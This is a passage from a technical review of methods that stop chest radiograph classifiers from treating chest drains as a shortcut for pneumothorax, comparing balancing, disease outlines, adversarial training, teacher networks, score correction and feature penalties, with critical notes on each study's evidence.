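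Balancing is sensitive to errors in the drain labels. Suppose that, in the example, 10% of films with drains are labelled as having none and 10% of films without drains are labelled as having one. If the developer gives the four labelled groups equal weight, drains will still appear on 61% of the pneumothorax films, down from 75%, and on 39% of the others, up from 25%. More than two-fifths of the original difference remains. Balancing is impossible if one of the groups is empty.

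Another option is to show the model where the disease is. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a 2021 attempt by the Munich group that had measured CheXNet's reliance on drains. Annotators outlined each pneumothorax along the detached edge of the lung and the chest wall, and expert radiologists checked the outlines. One part of the network learned to draw the lung edge, and a second part produced the disease score. If the first part marks a drain instead of the lung edge, the training penalty increases, whereas a label for the whole film would not reveal the mistake.

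The researchers compared two versions of this network on 3,062 supine films:

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training films | 112,120 | 75,067 |
| Training films with a pneumothorax | 4,992 | 3,993 |
| Share of these with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| AUROC, pneumothorax on one side | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| AUROC with a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| AUROC without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The gap between patients with and without a drain shrank from 0.17 to 0.06, and for pneumothoraces larger than 1 cm it was no longer statistically significant. Overall performance rose despite the smaller training set. The hardest test compared untreated pneumothoraces with negatives that had a drain. Algorithm 1 did no better than chance on this test, and Algorithm 2 did significantly better than it for pneumothoraces larger than 1 cm.

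The outlines may not explain all of the improvement. Algorithm 2 was also trained on films from several new hospitals, including the one that supplied the test films (about 3% of its training data). It used no positive films labelled only from a report. Dropping these could have helped on its own, because some of them probably no longer showed a pneumothorax. Algorithm 1 had outlines for nearly half of its positive films and still showed a large gap, possibly because it could still learn to rely on drains from the positives without outlines.

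Some bias remained for pneumothoraces under 1 cm. The researchers suggest that many of these were too small to outline, so the training set contained too few of them.

In 2022, Saab and colleagues proposed a related method that encourages a model to base its prediction on the diseased part of the image. Kina and Petersen note that this method requires boxes or outlines around the disease, and report that their own method outperformed it on SIIM-ACR films. Saab and colleagues also labelled the drains in that collection.

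### Balancing and adversarial training with predicted labels

When a collection has no drain labels, a developer can train a detector to supply them. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, did this while testing a coding agent, a program built on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 that writes and tests code in response to a clinician's request. A clinician warned that drains could act as a shortcut for pneumothorax on NIH films. The agent proposed this approach:

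1. Train a drain detector on the non-expert NEATX labels.
2. Use it to label every training film.
3. Balance the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain.
4. Train the pneumothorax model with gradient reversal. An extra classifier tries to detect the drain from the model's activations, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make that harder.
5. Blend pairs of films and soften the labels slightly, two standard ways of discouraging overconfidence.

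Gradient reversal trains the model not to encode the drain, which is a stronger requirement than not relying on it. It can also harm the model if the training films are unbalanced. In the worked example, the model finds a lung edge on 62.5% of films with a drain and 37.5% of films without one. The edge therefore helps predict the drain, so gradient reversal would discourage the model from encoding the edge. Balancing the films first removes this problem.

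The partial correlation between the pneumothorax prediction and the presence of a drain, which is meant to exclude the part of the link that comes from the disease itself, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that occurred on films with a drain fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% that Zhao and colleagues would expect if drains played no role. On films without drains, the AUROC rose in all five test collections, for example from 0.873 to 0.963 on VinDr-CXR and from 0.701 to 0.898 on films from a hospital in Nagoya.

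Removing a constant boost to the scores of films with drains can't explain the improvement, because the AUROC was calculated only on films without them. The model must have become better at reading the lungs, perhaps because it could no longer rely on the drain during training. The other changes could also have helped, and because the agent introduced several at once, the comparison can't separate their effects.

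At the default threshold, the improved model detected 68% of pneumothoraces without a drain but only 55% of those with one. This may be because the treated pneumothoraces were smaller or because the training overcorrected. In its instructions for clinicians, the agent listed patients who already have a drain among the groups in whom the model should not be used.

The drain labels used in these tests also came from the detector, which had 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy on held-out NEATX films. But like the earlier detector trained on NEATX, it may have marked too many drains on films without a pneumothorax, especially because the agent set its threshold at 0.05 to miss few drains. One of the test collections, SIIM-ACR, is a subset of the NIH films, so it does not test performance at a new hospital.

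### Borrowing from cleaner data

Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by training the network on another disease first. They trained a DenseNet-121 on the 14 labels of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, then on pneumonia in their own patients. Next, they froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on the skewed data to detect heart failure. The idea is that training on pneumonia won't teach the network an attribute unrelated to pneumonia, and that the last layer, with only about a thousand weights, can't learn it from scratch.

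These are the AUROCs for heart failure on the same 111 test patients as before, after training on fully skewed data:

| Attribute matched to heart failure | Ordinary training | Chest films first, then all layers | Chest films and pneumonia first, then last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Obesity | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

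The pacemaker row has the largest improvement, but most of it appeared when the researchers just trained the network on more chest films first, even though they then retrained every layer on the skewed data. Skewing the data by pacemaker had not clearly harmed performance, so the improvement probably comes from better general training rather than from removing a pacemaker shortcut.

The other attributes provide better evidence, although the method was only a partial remedy. The heart failure score's AUROC for predicting the patient's sex fell from 0.92 to 0.84, which is still high. In the experiments with blurred films, the method raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82 when the blur was hard to detect, matching a model trained on unskewed data. When the blur was about as easy to detect as a pacemaker, the AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.69.

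The method requires no device labels on the heart failure films, but it does require a first disease that is unrelated to the device. When Jabbour and colleagues made pneumonia strongly correlated with the easier kinds of blur too, most of the benefit disappeared. For drains, pleural effusion would be a poor choice because doctors also use drains to treat it. The initial training could also be a problem because one of its 14 labels is "Support Devices". The network therefore learns to detect devices before it trains on the first disease, and the last layer could use what it has learned.

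Boland and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on a small, carefully selected set of films without the shortcut, then trained a "student" network on the full, biased set. The training loss penalized the student for disagreeing with the labels and for giving different probabilities from the teacher's. The comparison with the teacher covered both the final output and probes attached to intermediate layers.

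Suppose the signs of a pneumothorax are faint and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.6 at some layer. If the student uses a shortcut to reach 0.95 at the same layer, its score is closer to the label but further from the teacher's. Training the student to match the teacher therefore discourages the overconfidence that Boland and colleagues had seen in networks trained with shortcuts. Matching the teacher at several layers worked better than matching only its final output, and a teacher fine-tuned on relevant medical images worked better than one trained only on everyday photographs.

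The student networks often performed about as well as a network trained on unbiased data, including on images from other sources. A small teacher could guide a larger student, which helps because a large network would overfit to the small set of clean films used to train the teacher. The full training set needs no shortcut labels, but someone still has to choose the teacher's films. If they overlook ECG cables, the teacher could learn to use them and pass the shortcut on to the student. The chest radiograph experiments used noise and small squares as shortcuts, so it is not yet clear how well the method works on real drains.

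### Correcting the scores for each drain group

Kina and Petersen start from the observation that an ordinary model learns a different baseline for films with and without a drain. They propose correcting each group's scores to what they would be if pneumothorax were equally common in both. The standard correction works on the odds, $r/(1-r)$. For a score $r$ in a group where the share of pneumothorax films was $\pi_g$, the corrected score $r'$ for a common share $\pi^*$ satisfies:

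$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

In the worked example, $\pi_g$ is 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without. With $\pi^*$ set to 0.5, the combined model's scores change like this:

| | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Edge found, drain | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Edge found, no drain | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| No edge found, drain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No edge found, no drain | 0.1 | 0.25 |

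The corrected scores equal those of a model that uses only the edge. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve to each group's validation films, weighting the films so that those with pneumothorax count for half of each group.

They trained models on 2,307 CheXpert films with the same 75% skew as the worked example. The test set had 100 films, split equally between the four combinations. These are some of the results:

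| Model | AUROC, pneumothorax with a drain against negatives without one | AUROC, pneumothorax without a drain against negatives with one |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| The same, last layer retrained on balanced films | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| DenseNet-121, adversarial training | 0.691 | 0.675 |
| DenseNet-121, corrected scores | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, ordinary training of the final layers | 0.893 | 0.568 |
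| MedSigLIP, corrected scores | 0.757 | 0.874 |

The DenseNet's original scores are close to the combined model's 0.97 and 0.28 in the worked example, and its corrected scores are close to the edge-only model's 0.75. This fits the researchers' view that the network had learned real signs of pneumothorax but that the drain overrode them. They write that the correction raised both scores to 0.73, but their results show that it lowered the first from 0.995. The corrected model would look much worse on a population in which nearly every patient with a drain has a pneumothorax and hardly anyone else has a drain.

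The correction should preserve the ranking of films within each drain group, so it can't improve detection among patients with the same drain status. It also wouldn't help a network that had learned nothing about the lungs. It may have overcorrected MedSigLIP, a general medical image model that the researchers kept frozen while training new final layers. After the correction, AUROC was higher in the comparison where drains should hurt performance. Drains may now have been lowering the score, although the untreated pneumothoraces might also have been easier to see.

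Each AUROC in the table comes from only 25 films with a pneumothorax and 25 without. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.14 around a value of 0.73, so the smaller differences between methods could easily be due to chance. The drain labels came from a detector with an AUROC of 0.84, and the researchers kept only the films with scores in the top or bottom tenth. The drains in the test may therefore have been unusually obvious, which could help explain why the shortcut was so strong.

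The biggest practical drawback is that the hospital has to know whether each new film shows a drain. If the drain detector missed the drain on a film with no lung edge, a score of 0.5 from the combined model would rise to 0.75 instead of falling to 0.25, causing a false alarm.

Kina and Petersen also describe a version that needs drain labels only during training. It adds a penalty when films with the same diagnosis have different average scores with and without a drain. In the worked example, the combined model would be penalized because it gives pneumothorax films an average score of 0.8 with a drain and 0.4 without. The edge-only model would not be penalized because it averages 0.625 for both. On SIIM-ACR films, the penalty raised the AUROC for the harder comparison from 0.496 to 0.584 and lowered it for the easier one from 0.991 to 0.926.

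### Penalising reliance on internal features

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, left the drain in the model's activations and trained the disease score not to respond to it. They worked at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their method adds this term to the training penalty:

$$\lambda\,(\nabla s\cdot v)^2$$

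Here $s$ is the disease logit, $v$ is a direction in the activations that represents the drain, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV measures. In the earlier example, with $v$ pointing along the drain neuron, the squared sensitivity is 9 for Model A and 0 for Model B.

In their chest radiograph experiment, 576 CheXpert training films had both a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 had neither. The drain therefore predicted the label perfectly across all 1,152 films, and ordinary training had no reason to prefer the lung edge. The image network, Rad-DINO, stayed frozen, and the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of it. They found the direction to penalise in this way:

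1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on Rad-DINO's activations, and keep the 120 features that best separate training films with and without a pneumothorax.
2. Ask an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, to describe each feature and score it from 0 to 10. In one version, the score was for marking a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the other, it was for marking medical equipment or any other cue that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax.
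3. Keep the features that scored at least 8. There were 24 in the tube version and 38 in the broader one, which also included ECG leads, printed text and image borders.
4. Use these features to rank 600 other films, separately for those with and without a pneumothorax. Pair films from the top 40% with films from the bottom 40%.
5. Average the differences in activations between the paired films to get the direction. Add further directions if the differences vary in several ways.

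Pairing films with the same diagnosis should keep the pneumothorax itself out of the direction. The entangled "drain" direction in the earlier example would have given Model B a squared sensitivity of 4, even though that model relies only on the lung edge.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% when the researchers trained the same linear layer on balanced films. Penalising a direction based on drain labels closed most of this gap. Some forms of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result when they used the agent's features and several directions at once. Penalising up to eight directions worked better than penalising one, perhaps because drains differ in side and position, or because the agent had found other cues that accompany them.

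Balanced training is a weak baseline here, since a coin toss would get 50% of each group right on average. The test set had 100 patients, 25 in each group, so the difference between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients. A 95% interval around 56% would extend nearly 20 percentage points either way. A drain detector produced the labels that defined the groups, so some patients may have been in the wrong group.

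The agent had no drain labels, but the experiment depended on them. The researchers balanced the 600 films by drain status and chose the penalty's settings by worst-group accuracy on another 100 labelled patients. A developer with 600 balanced films could also train the last layer on them directly. The method would be more useful if it worked with unselected films, which this experiment did not test.

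### Does the device have to be known in advance?

| Remedy | What developers need to know about the device | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced films | A label for every training film | Overall AUROC should fall where device and disease go together |
| Outlines of the disease | Nothing during training | Overall AUROC rose from 0.726 to 0.877, but the training films also changed |
| Balancing with adversarial training | Labels from a detector | Better without drains; sensitivity with drains was only 55% |
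| Training on another disease first | That the other disease is unrelated to the device | Improved on patients without the skew |
| Learning from a teacher network | How to choose a small set of films free of the shortcut | Often close to training on unbiased data |
| Corrected scores | A label for every validation film and every new patient | AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73 where drain and disease matched |
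| Penalty on internal features | No labels to name the features, but labels to balance films and choose settings | Worst group improved; the effect on overall accuracy is unclear |

Disease outlines are the strongest candidate for protecting a model against devices nobody has anticipated. The Munich researchers suggest that outlines could guard against hidden shortcuts, such as other catheters, because annotators mark the disease and don't have to list the shortcuts. However, the researchers tested only drains, and the approach suits diseases with a visible border. Heart failure would be hard to outline because it is a diagnosis rather than a finding on the film.

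The agent with the broader instructions may be another way to find unexpected devices, since developers can ask it about medical equipment in general. It flagged ECG leads as well as drains, but the researchers measured accuracy only in groups defined by drains, so their results don't show whether the penalty reduced reliance on the leads. An agent could also mistake a real sign of disease for a spurious cue, and the penalty would then train the model to ignore that sign.

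Labels are a smaller obstacle for a known device such as a drain, because a detector can produce them with little manual work. Checking a few hundred films by hand would show how often the detector is wrong, provided they include films without a pneumothorax. Training a model to report drains as a separate finding, as was done for Annalise CXR, may not be enough on its own, because the drain would still help the model predict pneumothorax.
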